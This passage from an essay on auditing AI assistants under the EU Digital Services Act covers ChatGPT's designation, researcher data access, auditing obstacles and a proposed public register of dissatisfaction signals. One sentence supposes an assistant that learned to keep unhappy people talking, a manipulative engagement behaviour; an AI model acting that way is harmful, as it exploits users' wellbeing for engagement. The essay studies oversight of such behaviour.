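Regulators can demand information that users can't see. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. OpenAI must comply with the Act's strictest duties by January 2027.

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation will require OpenAI to pay for independent audits and publish a repository of its adverts. Researchers vetted by a regulator can request internal data to study risks to society, and other researchers can use publicly accessible data from ChatGPT's interface.

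It is less clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The designation is based on its search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU, and many conversations don't use search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for counting the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to include in its risk assessment. The designation doesn't cover other companies' assistants or coding tools such as Cursor.

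The Act's record so far is modest. Large platforms have published yearly audit reports since late 2024, but these mainly assess whether a company has met its legal duties, and readers learn little about what a particular signal does from a report that a risk assessment exists. Vetted access to internal data began only in October 2025. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that is using it to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Access to public data has caused disputes, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access.

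A researcher who wants data on inferred dissatisfaction also has to connect it to a risk to society. Annoyance with a letter probably doesn't qualify. A concern that an assistant had learned to keep unhappy people talking would be much more likely to qualify, because the Act explicitly names mental wellbeing.

### What gets in the way

Developers could inspect the filter in Claude Code because it ran on users' computers. ChatGPT and most other assistants, however, process conversations on the company's servers. Researchers can intercept the data an app sends, as Kaplan and colleagues did with TikTok. They can learn that the app reports pauses, for example, but not what the company infers from them.

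Products also change faster than auditors can test them. Mosnar and colleagues needed about nine person-months of work over five months to repeat earlier studies of TikTok, and got different results. Boeker and Urman had found that following a creator affected the feed most, but in 2025 viewing time did. In five months, Cursor could in principle complete about 700 of its five-hour training cycles. Auditors can reduce the problem by running both arms of a test at the same time, so that an update affects both equally. Companies could help by keeping old versions available to auditors and by rerunning an agreed set of paired conversations before each release.

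Companies also block automated accounts, for the good reason that spammers use them. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. The team argues that the Digital Services Act permits researchers to break a platform's rules against such accounts when they study risks to society, but that right is of little use if the platform keeps deleting the accounts. Approved auditors need a way to register their accounts without letting the company recognise them and treat them better than real users.

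The hardest conflict is with privacy. To check whether an inference was right, somebody may have to read the conversation, and a user who hid her annoyance from the assistant hasn't agreed to share it with an auditor. Test accounts avoid this problem but can't show how often the assistant misjudges real users. To measure that, auditors could ask a random sample of users for permission to read their conversations, or run the analysis on the company's own systems and take away only totals. Either method is better than copying private conversations in bulk to a university, but people who give permission may differ from those who refuse, and an auditor who sees only totals has to trust the company's data.

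### A public record of signals

Much of this work would be easier if companies published a record of the signals they use, with an entry for each one. Here is what an imaginary company's entry might contain.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Signal | A second request for the same thing within two minutes |
| Where the software records it | On the company's servers, for all users |
| Inference | Probably dissatisfied with the first answer |
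| Accuracy | 39% of flags right and 60% of dissatisfied users found, from a survey in March; separate figures by language and age |
| Purposes | Monthly count of failed answers; offer of another version |
| Purposes ruled out | Advertising, personal profiles, model training |
| Recipients | The product team, as totals only |
| Retention | Label deleted when the conversation ends; totals kept for two years |
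| User's choices | Can switch the offers off; can object to the count |
| Evidence of benefit | Result of the latest withheld-response experiment, with a link |
| Changes | Date and description of every change to this entry |

The list of purposes the company has ruled out would be especially useful, because regulators could hold the company to it. Outside testers could use the dates of rule changes to check whether a shift in the assistant's behaviour followed a change in the rules.

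Some systems are hard to describe in such a table. A model trained on whole conversations may respond to cues that nobody chose or listed, such as a user's habit of apologising before she gives up. The company can still publish what data the model was trained on, what the reward signal favours, and how the model performed in paired tests. It should also say that it doesn't know which cues the model uses.
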